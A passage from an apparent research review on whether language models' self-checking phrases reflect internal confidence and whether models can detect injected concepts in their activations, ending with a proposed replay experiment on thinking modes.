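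Lee and colleagues chose points with a success rate of zero, so a second sample could only match or exceed it. When they drew up to 64 continuations from 76 such points without any cue, 28 of the points produced a success. Some of the apparent benefit of a doubt cue is therefore chance. The unrelated hints control for this, so the fairest estimate of the cue's effect is its advantage over them.

That advantage is evidence that the phrase itself has some effect, since the inserted words were the only difference. But the researchers inserted expressions of doubt only into incorrect chains, and the same words might lead a model away from a correct answer.

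More reasoning also doesn't always help. In a later test, the researchers trained a 4B model to call a stronger model for help when it got stuck. Allowing these calls raised the success rate by 5.3 percentage points on average, while blocking them and forcing up to 512 more tokens of reasoning produced almost no gain.

These results count against a simple version of the habit account in which "wait" helps wherever it appears. Its effect depends on the model's situation, and a model with a working signal could write the word only when it helps. To test whether models do this, researchers would have to compare instances of "wait" that a model wrote itself with instances inserted at other points of similar difficulty.

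### Six states or six prompts

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) make a much broader claim in *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*. They argue that language models have at least six separate internal states that regulate their reasoning. These concern awareness of being evaluated, the model's assessment of its own ability, perceived risk, computational effort, the audience's expertise and how strictly to keep to the task.

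To find each state, they put one of two opposite instructions before the same question. For ability, they told the model either that it is an expert in mathematics or that it is a small model that often makes mistakes. For effort, they asked it either to answer immediately with no explanation or to take its time and show its reasoning. They made 200 pairs for each state and trained a linear probe to distinguish the two versions using the hidden state at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything.

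The best probes averaged 63% accuracy in Qwen3-0.6B, 85% in Qwen3-14B and almost 100% in Qwen3-30B. But a probe could succeed just by recognising the instruction, because one version contains the word "expert" and the other contains "mistakes", and the hidden state may retain a trace of these words. The model's actual ability is the same under both instructions.

The results by layer make this explanation more likely. In Qwen3-30B, the probe for effort was already 100% accurate after the first layer, and the one for evaluation was 99%. At that depth, attention has moved information from the instruction to the last token only once, and the model has done little computation that could amount to an assessment. Accuracy for audience expertise rose more slowly, from 64% to 99% by layer 31, so that probe may detect something more abstract than individual words.

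The results for the two largest models, Qwen3-235B and Llama-4-Scout, are also less reliable than they look. Every accuracy in their layer-by-layer tables is a multiple of one seventh, such as 0.43, 0.57 or 0.86. This suggests a test set of only seven prompts, although the paper reports using 400 examples per state, with a fifth held out for testing.

To test whether their probes transfer, Li and colleagues applied them to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Average accuracy was 94% for Qwen3-14B and 80% for Qwen3-30B. This is good evidence that the probes don't depend on mathematical content. But the instruction templates stayed the same, so a probe that detects only their wording should transfer too. A more relevant test would use instructions that share no words with the originals.

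They also argue that the six states are independent because the probes' directions are nearly at right angles. But random vectors with thousands of entries are nearly at right angles too, and six differently worded pairs of instructions could easily give six different directions. When the researchers instead compared the average change in hidden states for each pair, a single shared component explained 68% to 97% of the variation, which they interpret as a signal that someone has modified the prompt.

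Steering could show that these directions do more than record the prompt. In the most striking result, Qwen3-14B answered 4 of 16 GSM8K questions correctly (25%) when steered towards low ability, 6 (38%) without steering and 7 (44%) when steered towards high ability. Qwen3-30B gave 14, 14 and 13 correct answers under the same conditions.

A token limit may instead explain the 14B result. The 14B model's answers averaged only about 150 words, and the paper dismisses an earlier run of the 30B model as an artefact of a 256-token limit. If the 14B model had the same limit, its accuracy may largely reflect how often it finished answering before reaching it.

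As the researchers steered from low to high ability, the average number of self-corrections per answer fell from 1.19 to 0.75 in the 14B model and from 4.31 to 3.13 in the 30B model, as the signal account predicts. But hedging rose in the 30B model, and self-corrections didn't fall in the 0.6B model. The researchers also compared their vectors only with no steering and with the reverse direction, not with random vectors of the same size.

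Li and colleagues also added all six directions at once and checked whether each related aspect of the model's style changed as predicted. Across all five models, 16 of 30 did, where chance would give 15 on average. They emphasise the result for Qwen3-30B, in which five of six did.

### Separating the state from the text

Evidence is still missing for a single internal variable that both tracks the model's errors and causes it to check its work. Correctness probes have found directions in the hidden states that roughly track errors, and steering experiments have found directions that cause the model to write phrases like "wait", but these directions are different. Researchers could test for a link by changing the internal state while keeping the text fixed, then changing the text while keeping the state fixed.

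Researchers would first need a unit direction w that predicts a model's own errors better than a reader can. They would then replay a chain up to "17 + 26 = 44" and steer along w at the tokens of the result, towards "unsure" in some runs and "sure" in others. As a control, they would steer with random vectors of the same size. They would measure whether the model writes a checking phrase, whether it redoes the sum, and whether it arrives at 43. Repeating the experiment with the correct result would show whether steering improves the model's corrections or just produces more checks.

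Some of these runs should block phrases like "wait" and "let me check" for the next few tokens. If steering the model toward "unsure" still makes it redo the sum, the state can cause revision without the phrase.

For the other half, the researchers would leave the result alone and insert either "Wait" or a neutral word such as "So". Reading "Wait" may itself make the model less confident, however. To prevent this, the researchers can hold the confidence component at its value in the neutral run, c₀, by replacing each later hidden state h with

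h′ = h + (c₀ − h · w) w

Here h · w is the component's current value. If it is 0.3 and was 0.8 in the neutral run, the formula adds 0.5w and leaves the rest of the hidden state unchanged.

| Intervention | Signal account | Habit account |
|---|---|---|
| Steer towards "unsure", same text | More checks and more corrected errors | No more than with a random vector |
| Steer towards "unsure", phrases banned | The model still redoes the sum | No effect |
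| Insert "Wait", confidence free to change | Benefit, if the word lowers confidence | Benefit |
| Insert "Wait", confidence held fixed | Little or no benefit | Same benefit |

The results could easily be mixed. Low confidence could make "wait" more likely, and the word itself could then help the model. If the model stores its confidence in more than one direction, a benefit that remains when researchers try to hold confidence fixed would be weaker evidence for the habit account. Researchers could check this by training a new probe on the altered hidden states. If the new probe can still predict errors, they haven't held confidence fixed.

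## Whether models can control and report their internal states

In studies of phrases like "let me check", researchers can only estimate the internal state that the phrase might express. If they instead create the state themselves, or tell the model to produce it, they know what an accurate report would be. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did both with several Claude models from Anthropic, where he works.

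His experiments rely on concept vectors. To make one for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread", recorded the hidden state just before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for other words:

v(bread) = h(bread) − mean of h(w) over other words w

The subtraction removes what all the prompts have in common, so the remaining vector mostly reflects the word.

### Thinking about one thing while writing another

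To test whether a model can control its internal states, Lindsey had it copy a sentence after being told either to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or not to think about it. Lindsey then measured the cosine similarity between the hidden states at the sentence's tokens and the concept vector for that word.

Every Claude model represented the word more strongly when told to think about it, though most represented it somewhat even when told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as a direct instruction. Prompts that only mentioned the word, such as "I often think about aquariums" and its negation, produced a much smaller difference or none.

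In Opus 4.1 and other recent models, the word's representation faded to baseline by the last layer, so it had practically no effect on what the model wrote. In the older Claude 3 models, it remained above baseline. A model can therefore represent content in its middle layers that does not appear in its text.

As in replay, the copied sentence is the same in both conditions, so the earlier instruction must have caused the difference in hidden states. But the difference could be an ordinary effect of the changed context, because the word "aquariums" is in the prompt and attention heads can retrieve it at every token of the sentence.

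Lindsey himself suggests a simple mechanism of this kind, attention tagging. The instruction might change the keys of certain tokens so that they attract more attention or less. Because "don't" comes before "aquariums" in the prompt, the key for "aquariums" could already differ between the two conditions. If a head gives the word a weight of 0.06 in one condition and 0.02 in the other, it adds three times as much of the word's value vector to each token of the sentence in the first condition. This process doesn't require the model to represent what it is thinking about.

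A 2026 replication supports this explanation. The researchers tested 14 open models from three families, ranging from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, with thinking turned off. All 14 showed the effect, with no clear trend by size, although there were only a few models per family. The researchers consider attention tagging more likely than metacognition because even models with under a billion parameters showed the effect.

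Results from small models can't show how large models control their internal states, and the replication did not trace the attention heads involved. But attention tagging is enough to explain the main results. Lindsey acknowledges that this kind of control may not require introspection. The experiment also tests only regulation, which is one half of metacognition.

### Injecting a concept and asking about it

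To test monitoring, Lindsey added concept vectors to the model's hidden states and asked whether it detected anything. The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and will do so in half of the trials. At one layer, from just before the question until the end of the answer, he replaced each hidden state h with

h′ = h + αv

where v is the concept vector and α is the strength of the injection.

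A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, claimed to detect an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the concept correctly. The claim had to come first because adding the vector for "ocean" makes a model more likely to write "ocean", and once the word is in the text, the model can infer the injection from it. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers.

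Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models in the study, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the layer and injection strength that worked best. For Opus 4.1, that layer was about two-thirds of the way up the model. None of the publicly released models claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. That result is compatible with a true false-positive rate of up to 3%, still far below 20%.

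The model usually failed to report weak injections, and very strong ones made its text incoherent. Sometimes it denied detecting an injection but wrote about the injected concept anyway, as in "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

Among the other Claude models, success did not closely follow general ability, and post-training seemed to matter more. Base models often reported injections that had not happened, and none had more correct detections than false ones. Some versions trained to avoid refusals also gave many false positives, although three of them detected injections significantly more often than they falsely reported them. Post-training may therefore teach a model when to deny an injection as much as how to detect one.

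Lindsey tested two simple explanations for the successes. The first was that the vectors just made the model more likely to say "yes", but they didn't have this effect on unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". The second was that the model claimed an injection because doing so let it write about the concept. He changed the prompt so that the model could discuss any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still reported the injection in 18% of 50 trials.

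The explanation in the prompt seems to help a great deal. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but the model appeared to identify something about the injection in just 2 of 50 answers.

In another experiment, he wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as the model's reply and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The model normally called it an accident. When he injected the vector for "bread" before the reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to claim that it had meant to say the word, but injecting the vector after the reply did not have this effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its earlier hidden states, which may include a prediction of its own reply.

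### Four criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey counts a description of an internal state as introspective only if it meets four criteria. The table applies them to a model that writes "I'm not sure about 43. Let me check."

| Criterion | Requirement | How the statement could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The description is correct | The model's hidden states indicate high confidence |
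| Grounding | A different state would have led to a different description | The model would write this at any level of confidence |
| Internality | The state affects the description inside the model, not through text it has already written | The model inferred its doubt from its own hesitant wording |
| Metacognitive representation | The model represents the state as a fact about itself before describing it | Low confidence made these words likely, but nothing represented the confidence |

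The last criterion is the hardest to test. Suppose researchers ask a model what it is thinking about and stimulate whatever makes it write "love". It may begin "I am thinking about" because the question calls for those words, then write "love" because the stimulation makes that word likely. The result would look like a report, even though the model had no representation of its own state until it finished the sentence.

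A model may name an injected concept only because the injection makes it more likely to say that word. Asking first whether there is an injected thought makes this explanation less likely, because the answer "yes" isn't the injected word. Lindsey regards a correct "yes" only as indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation.

*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) illustrates the difference between naming an injected concept and detecting it. The researchers gave two models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let them complete a sentence naming the thought. Mamba-3 ranked the right word first for 49 of 101 concepts, and Nemotron for 93 of 99. The researchers acknowledge that this does not establish that the models would have detected the injection on their own, since the prompt already included the "yes".

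### Learning to label activations from examples

In neurofeedback, people see a live measurement of their own brain activity and learn to control it. Researchers have adapted the idea to test whether language models can monitor their hidden states. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe a version by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), which works as follows:

1. Train a probe on the model's hidden states to distinguish descriptions of acceptable actions from descriptions of unethical ones. This gives a direction w.
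2. For each description, calculate the score w · h, where h is the model's hidden state, and label the description according to whether its score falls in the higher or lower group.
3. In a new run, show the model a series of descriptions with their labels, and ask it to label another.

The model receives no explanation of what the labels mean. Ji-An and colleagues took accurate labelling as evidence that models can monitor their own activations. They also tried replacing the probe's direction with principal components, the directions along which the hidden states vary most.

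Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, applied the method to conflicting answers. For example, a prompt might claim that the capital of France is New York and then ask for the capital. They copied hidden states from the model's reasoning, one at a time, into a separate prompt, replacing the x in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted that hidden state as encoding Paris. The *belief dominance* of an answer is the share of hidden states that encode it, so if 40 of 200 states encode Paris, its belief dominance is 0.2.

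The researchers sorted these values into low, medium and high, showed each model 30 labelled questions, and asked it to label new ones. Random guessing would score 33%. Gemma-3-27B scored 42% to 48% on factual questions and 39% to 43% on questions about what a pronoun refers to. Llama-3.3-70B scored 46% to 54% on the factual questions but only 34% to 35% on the pronoun questions.

They then injected a hidden state encoding the false answer, without changing the text, while the model labelled a question. The share of factual questions that Gemma labelled "high" for the false answer rose from 17% to 47%. The labels therefore depended on the hidden states and not just on the words in the prompt.

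However, the researchers calculated belief dominance from an earlier run in which the model reasoned about the question, so the labels don't describe the model's state when it gives them. In the labelling run, the model only has to produce a number. It could label a question correctly by predicting how it would respond, which is a kind of self-knowledge but not a report on its current state.

### Labels that the input gives away

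Singh and colleagues argue that an introspection test must require both *privileged access* and *second-order computation*. Privileged access means that nobody could get the answer from the input alone. In second-order computation, the model represents something about its own representations instead of just using them.

Singh and colleagues found that the neurofeedback tasks fail the first condition. In the ethics task, a model might just learn that one label goes with unethical actions. To prevent this, they shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The new labels still came from the model's activations along the probe's direction in the hidden states, but they no longer matched anything obvious in the text. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to about what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

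Simple classifiers trained on the token vectors that enter the first layer predicted the labels based on principal components at least as well as the model did with the same number of examples. The classifiers had no access to anything the model computes in its layers.

Singh and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the belief dominance labels from only the token vectors for two names, such as "France" and the false answer "Rome". For Gemma, the classifiers were right 57% of the time about the true answer's dominance and 50% about the false answer's, compared with 48% and 42% for the model itself. For Llama, they scored 50% and 55%, compared with the model's 46% and 54%. The comparison favors the classifiers, because they could train on up to 450 examples, while the models were given only 30.

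These results remove the evidence for privileged access, but they do not show that models lack it. The shuffled labels are an especially hard test because a hidden state in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers. Even a system that could read all of them perfectly might need far more examples to work out which arbitrary direction the labels follow.

Singh and colleagues also propose an explanation of the injection result that doesn't involve introspection. A model might estimate the dominance of "New York" from something simple, such as how well known the city is. Injecting a representation of New York could alter this estimate and so change the label. The label would depend on a hidden state, but so do all of a model's outputs, including ones that nobody would call introspective. For example, a model uses its internal representation of a film review's sentiment when it classifies the review as negative.

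### Unusual states without an injection

Lindsey's injection experiment meets the first condition because nothing in the text reveals the injection. Singh and colleagues object that it doesn't test whether the model detects the injection itself or only that its state is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, the model's state is unusual exactly when a researcher has altered it, so either ability would produce the same score.

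They therefore added "gaslight" trials, in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept and that everything it wants to say relates to that concept. This may put the model into an unusual state, but no vector is injected. They used open models because outsiders cannot inject vectors into Claude.

When the only options were "injection" and "no injection", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of some correct detections and very few false positives. Llama did considerably better than Claude. But both models classified many gaslight trials as injections.

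The researchers then added a third possible answer, that someone had manipulated the text. Llama performed near chance and tended to choose "injection", while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B also largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two answers but failed with three. So these models' reports can't be specific to injections. Claude might do better, but no one has tested this.

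A model that confuses the two causes may still be monitoring itself. A person can notice that they have a song in their head without knowing whether they heard it that morning. Likewise, a model could represent that it is preoccupied with bread but be unable to tell whether the prompt or an injection caused this. Singh and colleagues accept this. They also accept that passing their test would not prove second-order computation, because a model could learn to recognise the typical signs of an injection without representing its own states.

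### Heads that detect and locate an injection

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines the components behind these reports and answers several of the objections. The researchers show a model ten numbered words and inject a concept vector at one of them, or at none. The model has to answer with the number of the affected word or "none", and the researchers score only the first token.

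The table shows the results with the labels 0 to 9 in order. A model that picked one of the ten words at random would find the injection 10% of the time.

| Condition | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept vector: finds the right word | 48.3% | 71.6% | 84.2% |
| Random vector of the same size: finds the right word | 0.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Concept's name in the list, no injection: picks that name | 1.0% | 9.6% | 3.2% |
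| No injection: answers "none" | 96.7% | 70.0% | 93.3% |

In this design, the model has to choose among ten positions and "none", so a general tendency to say "yes" cannot explain its answers. Zou and colleagues report that Hahami and colleagues found such a tendency in earlier yes-or-no tests. The design also prevents the model from inferring the injection from its own answer and does not need another model as a judge.

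The results are less reliable with other labels. When the researchers shuffled the digits, Llama named a position in 26 of the 30 prompts that had no injection.

A large disturbance is not enough to make the models name a position. With random vectors, they did so no more often than without any injection. The comparison favours the concepts, because the researchers kept only the 300 that the model located best in earlier trials but did not select among the random vectors. But this selection can't explain the result for Gemma. Its accuracy was 0.00% over 180,000 trials with 600 random vectors, so choosing the best of them would not have helped.

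Zou and colleagues then used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. A set of 32 heads in the middle layers, which they call *gate heads*, affects whether the model reports an injection at all. When they replaced the outputs of these heads with outputs from a run without an injection, the models answered "none" much more often, even though the injected vector was still there. When they patched outputs from a run with an injection into a run without one, the models reported injections that had not happened.

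One or two heads in a later layer, the *router heads*, affect which position the model names. After an injection, they attend more to the token just after the affected word. The researchers also combined the gate heads' outputs from an injection at one word with the router heads' outputs from an injection at another. The models named the word from the router heads' run 38% to 40% of the time and the word from the gate heads' run 3% to 5%.

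Supplying the router heads' outputs did not fully restore the reports when the gate heads were in their uninjected state. Zou and colleagues therefore argue that the model doesn't translate the injection directly into a position, and that this is indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. They also cite Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), who used another method and found a similar arrangement, in which early features responded to the injection and suppressed later features that produce a default "no".

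Singh and colleagues would probably not accept this as second-order computation. Their example is a rule that reports tampering whenever a hidden state is longer than some threshold. The rule detects internal changes accurately without representing anything about itself. A burglar alarm would also have gates and routers if one circuit controlled whether it sounded and another controlled which room it displayed. Zou and colleagues hold that detecting an internal change can count as introspection if it meets Lindsey's criteria. The disagreement is partly about the definition of introspection, so finding more heads will not resolve it.

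The gaslight objection also still applies. Putting the concept's name in the list controlled for its meaning, but one more word in a list of ten unrelated words isn't unusual. Zou and colleagues did not test a prompt that makes the model preoccupied with a concept.

A further problem is that the injections worked best at the first layer in Llama and Gemma and the fourth in Qwen, with vectors three to six times as long as the original hidden state. At such early layers, a hidden state mostly represents the word at that position, so the models may have been detecting a strange input rather than anything comparable to a thought. Lindsey's injections worked best at much later layers.

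### Changes that models don't report

Models seem not to report some internal changes. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, Ferrara (2026) altered the computation of eight open models with up to 15 billion parameters by setting activations to zero, scaling them, adding noise or replacing them. He then asked the models whether anything had changed. None of the eight answered better than chance. On Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, he ran 11,216 pairs of trials with and without an intervention, and the models' answers distinguished the two conditions with an AUROC of 0.5007.

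The hidden states did contain the information, since a linear probe detected interventions in the same two models with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report interventions classified all 100 new interventions and all 100 unaltered runs correctly. The original models lacked a connection between this information and their answers, which training could supply.

The result for the original Qwen2.5-7B may partly reflect how it answers. It gave the same yes-or-no answer every time, which guarantees an AUROC of 0.5 whatever its hidden states contain. Its stated confidence was lower after interventions, with an AUROC of 0.647. This might reflect monitoring, but damage to the computation could also lower it directly.

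Ferrara's results suggest a refinement of Singh and colleagues' explanation. Models seem to report recognisable concepts that don't fit the context, whether these come from an injection or a gaslight prompt, rather than irregularities in general. If they were sensitive to any irregularity, noise and random vectors should trigger reports too. But the models in Zou and colleagues' study ignored random vectors. In Lindsey's study, Opus 4.1 reported them in only 9 of 100 trials, even when they were much larger than the concept vectors needed to be. The refinement is tentative because the studies used different models and questions.

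Zou and colleagues' analysis of the gate heads helps explain why some concepts are easier to report than others. Injecting an easily located concept changed the keys only 8% to 22% more than injecting a poorly located one, but the gate heads' queries picked up the change 20% to 80% more strongly. Whether a model reports a change therefore depends on whether certain heads happen to read the direction of that change. Zou and colleagues mention that Gurnee and colleagues (2026) have studied more generally which representations a model can put into words.

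### What this means for self-checking text

Lindsey found that detecting an injected thought and disowning a reply that was written for the model depended on different layers. He suspects that models use several narrow mechanisms rather than one general ability. Evidence that a model can report one internal state, such as an injected concept, is therefore weak evidence that it can report another, such as its confidence that 17 + 26 = 43.

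Internality is also much harder to establish in a chain of thought. In the injection experiments, the text contains no clue to the right answer, whereas a chain that includes "17 + 26 = 44" contains the mistake itself. A model can write "wait" after adding the numbers again, just as it could when checking someone else's work. This may be a useful check, but "wait" would then be a response to the text, not a report on the model's internal state.

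The experiment with the supplied reply comes closest to self-checking, because the model's answer depended on hidden states from before the supplied word. Something similar could happen when researchers change a 43 in a chain of thought to 44. If the model had predicted 43, the mismatch could lead it to write "wait", which would then have the kind of internal cause that the signal account requires.

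This would also complicate experiments with altered steps. A model has usually predicted the mistakes it makes itself, so there is little or no mismatch to detect. Models might therefore catch inserted errors more often than their own. If so, the high rate of corrections that Kang and colleagues found after editing addition problems would overstate how well models notice their own errors. Lindsey did not study chains of thought, but researchers could test this by comparing how often a model corrects the same wrong number when it made the error itself and when the error was inserted.

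A model's report may be only partly grounded in its internal states. Claude sometimes described an injected thought as feeling intense or artificial, but Lindsey notes that his experiments can't verify such details. A model that writes "I'm not sure about 43, because I may have forgotten to carry the one" could likewise be right that it is uncertain but wrong about why.

Most of these experiments also asked for immediate answers. Zou and colleagues scored a single token, and the replication of the control experiment was run with thinking turned off. In one of Lindsey's tests, the model had to copy a sentence and separately name a concept that he had injected while it read the sentence. The Opus models did substantially worse when he removed the instruction to answer immediately. We therefore can't assume that any access these models have to their internal states lasts through a long chain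 of thought.

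## A controlled test of the question

The experiment proposed below gives a model the same reasoning text with thinking on and with thinking off, which none of the experiments described so far did. All its results are imaginary. A reader could run it on an open model such as Qwen3-8B, which has a thinking switch and 1,152 attention heads (36 layers of 32).

The test adapts the letter-counting task of Xue and colleagues. It presents 40 numbered letters in one message, 22 of one target letter and 18 of the other. Direct answers to such problems were close to guessing, which leaves room for intermediate text to improve them. Xue and colleagues showed one letter per turn, however, and they warn that a single message could give a different pattern, so a pilot run should check that direct answers are still poor.

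### Two factors

The first factor is thinking mode, on or off. The second is the text between the question and the answer:

- *None*: the model answers immediately.
- *Own reasoning*: a chain that the model wrote for this problem, cut before the first sentence that names the answer, so that the model can't just copy the letter.
- *Filler*: a row of dots with as many tokens as the chain.
- *Shuffled*: the sentences of the chain in random order.
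- *Other question*: a chain of the same length about two different target letters.
- *Summary*: one correct line, such as "E: 22, H: 18".

Each text ends with the same words, "The more frequent letter is". The researcher replays it in both modes and records the margin, which is the model's score for the correct letter minus its score for the wrong one. Replaying involves no sampling, so temperature matters only when the model first writes its chains, and it should be the same for all of them. Half the chains should come from thinking mode and half from a model with thinking off that is told to count step by step. If all the chains were in the style of one mode, an apparent mode effect might only reflect how familiar that style is.

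The test needs a definition of thinking "off" that allows reasoning text. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026), a paper on training models with both thinking and non-thinking modes, calls a response non-thinking if its thinking part is empty, so the mode depends on whether that part contains text. Here the mode depends only on the position of the closing marker. The order is opening marker, text, closing marker, answer when thinking is on, and opening marker, closing marker, text, answer when it is off. Both versions contain the same tokens, apart from line breaks.

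If there is no text, the two orders are identical, so the design has eleven distinct conditions rather than twelve. Once the line breaks match, any difference between the modes in this condition comes from a bug in the code.

| Comparison | What it isolates |
|---|---|
| Filler minus none | Extra length and extra positions to compute at |
| Other question minus filler | The style of reasoning, without useful content |
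| Own reasoning minus other question | Relevant content |
| Own reasoning minus shuffled | The order of the steps |
| Summary minus filler of the same length | A finished count |
| On minus off, same text | Mode, plus the position of the closing marker |

### Why the switch needs its own control

The modes almost certainly differ somewhat, because attention heads can attend to the empty chain, as Yan and colleagues found in Qwen3-4B.

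To estimate how much of it comes from moving a marker, the researcher can leave thinking off and add a pair of ordinary tags, such as tags for a note. In one run the tags enclose the text, and in another they stand empty in front of it. The mode effect is then

M = (on − off) − (tags around the text − tags before the text)

where each term is the margin in that run. The same subtraction works for other measures, such as how far the hidden states of the replayed text move.

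Another check is to switch thinking off in a second way. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025), a study of when models should skip reasoning, gives a template that fills the thinking section with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." If "off" is a general state, this sentence and the empty chain should shift the hidden states of later text in similar directions. If the directions are unrelated, the model is probably responding to the specific wording.

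The researcher can also block attention from the answer query to the markers in both modes. Any remaining effect of the mode must have reached the answer through other tokens, as we would expect if the mode changed how the model processes the text.

### Supplying and altering the counts

Xue and colleagues propose two interventions to test whether written counts are what helps the model. The first supplies accurate intermediate counts alongside the letters and compares them with uninformative text of the same length. Here, the researcher could extend the summary with running totals after every ten letters. The counts then account for this share of the benefit of reasoning:

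share = (counts − uninformative text) / (own reasoning − filler)

If the model's own reasoning raises the margin from 0.2 to 8.2 and the counts alone raise it to 7.2, the counts alone produce 7/8 of the gain, or about 88%. That would show that a finished count is nearly enough for a good answer, but not whether a thinking model builds the count from the letters or already had one in its hidden states.

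The second intervention alters the model's written counts or disrupts attention to them. If the chain gives 22 Es and 18 Hs, the researcher swaps the totals wherever they appear, because the model might otherwise use an unchanged copy. A model that uses the totals should now answer H. To disrupt attention, the researcher blocks the answer query from attending to the counts. In a control run, the researcher blocks it from attending to the same number of other tokens in the chain.

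Xue and colleagues also want to know how altered counts affect the integration kernel, the weight of each letter in the final answer. In the earlier equation, the final score depends on the written difference D, with weight β, and directly on each letter, with weight dᵢ. When the counts are correct, regression cannot separate β from the dᵢ. Suppose the researcher rewrites every chain to state 22 Es and 18 Hs, whatever the letters were. Then βD is the same in every trial, and the kernel contains only the dᵢ. With β = 2 and dᵢ between 0 and 0.1, the kernel would fall from about 2 at every position to almost 0. If it stayed near 2, that would mean the letters affect the answer other than through the written totals.

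### How many problems

A chain of 500 tokens gives 500 measurements of the hidden states, but they all come from one problem and tend to be similar. If measurements from the same problem have a correlation of 0.2, treating them as independent makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(1 + 499 × 0.2), or about 10. The researcher therefore uses the problem as the unit of analysis, averaging over tokens to get one number per problem and condition, and then compares conditions within each problem.

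Confidence intervals should follow the same rule and be computed by resampling whole problems, each with all its conditions. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) resamples source prompts 1,000 times for its patching results. Xue and colleagues resample whole conversations because the ten games in a conversation affect each other.

The number of problems depends on the paired effect size d, the mean difference between two conditions divided by the standard deviation of that difference across problems. To detect an effect 80% of the time with a two-sided 5% threshold, the researcher needs roughly

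n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / d)²

For d = 0.3, this gives 88 problems. Detecting the mode effect M takes more, because M is one difference subtracted from another. If the two differences are independent and equally variable, M's standard deviation is √2 times that of either difference, and detecting the same average effect takes about 175 problems.

Finding no significant difference would not show that mode has no effect. With 88 problems, the 95% confidence interval extends 0.21 standard deviations on either side of the estimate. If the true effect is zero, the researcher needs about 860 problems for an 80% chance of showing that it is smaller than 0.1 standard deviations.

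### Choosing and testing heads

Testing all 1,152 heads separately at the 5% threshold would produce about 58 false positives if no head differed between the modes. Holm's correction, which Xue and colleagues use for the 20 positions in one of their kernels, sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/1,152 (about 0.00004), the next with 0.05/1,151 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. At the first threshold, detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations in a single head takes about 270 problems.

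It takes less work to choose a group of heads on one set of problems and test the whole group once on another. The second set is essential because, even if the mode affected no head, the most extreme difference among the 1,152 heads would typically be more than three standard errors from zero in the first set. That head's expected difference in the second set would be zero.

Thinking and direct-answer trials should count equally when choosing the heads. Xue and colleagues ranked heads for their comparison by attention to the letters in thinking trials only, which could miss heads that matter only for direct answers.

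### The causal step

Activation patching can show whether a difference in hidden states affects the answer. The researcher copies hidden states from the run with thinking on into the run with thinking off. Because the text is the same in both runs, its tokens line up exactly. If the margin is 8.2 with thinking on, 7.2 with it off and 7.9 after the patch, the patch restores 70% of the difference.

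Random controls should match the chosen set in the number of heads in each layer and the size of the change. Shan and colleagues matched layers but not size. In one test, their chosen set included 17 of the 32 heads in layer 22, which left only 15 for the control, so they had to draw random heads from the whole model instead. Smaller sets avoid this problem.

The direction of patching also matters, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Patching from the thinking-on run into the thinking-off run tests whether the copied states are sufficient for the thinking-on result, while patching the other way tests whether the states being replaced are necessary for it. If either of two attention heads can produce the result alone, disrupting one has no effect, but restoring one when both are disrupted recovers the result. If the result requires both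 heads, disrupting either one removes it, and restoring only one doesn't bring it back. The researcher should therefore patch in both directions.

Other heads may also compensate for an ablated one. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which the other heads made up about 70% of the lost contribution, so a head that contributes 1.0 would appear to contribute 0.3. Shan and colleagues saw signs of this in Qwen3-8B, where ablating a few heads increased later layers' attention to the next record.

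The margin can produce a false positive. Suppose swapped totals give the correct letter a margin of −6. A patch that only damages the model may make the two scores equal, and the resulting margin of 0 looks like half of a recovery to +6. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's score separately. They also generally prefer patching from a second prompt to setting activations to zero. Zhang and Nanda found in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) that the choice of method can change the conclusions.

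Steering would be another causal test, and Liu and Honavar (2026) come close to running it in *Thinking Leakage*. In three models, they took the average hidden state in text written with thinking on and subtracted the average in text written with thinking off. Adding the resulting vector at every token while thinking was off closed about 70% of the accuracy gap between the two modes on 120 competition mathematics problems. A control vector, built from the clean solutions that follow a chain of thought, gave no comparable gain.

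But the two modes had produced different text, so the vector may encode writing style. At the steering strength that gave the highest accuracy, the models used typical reasoning words 89% to 97% as often as in thinking mode, so the extra reasoning could explain the gain in accuracy. In the design proposed here, the researcher would compute the vector from replays of the same text and test it on fixed text, so the model could not benefit from writing more.

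One of Liu and Honavar's controls is worth copying. They took models that had been further trained with thinking off and reversed the shift this training had caused along the vector. In the nine models that had improved while shifting towards thinking, the reversal removed 54.5% of the gain on average. In the two that had got worse while shifting away, it raised accuracy. If the intervention had simply damaged the models, accuracy should have fallen in both groups.

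### What each claim predicts

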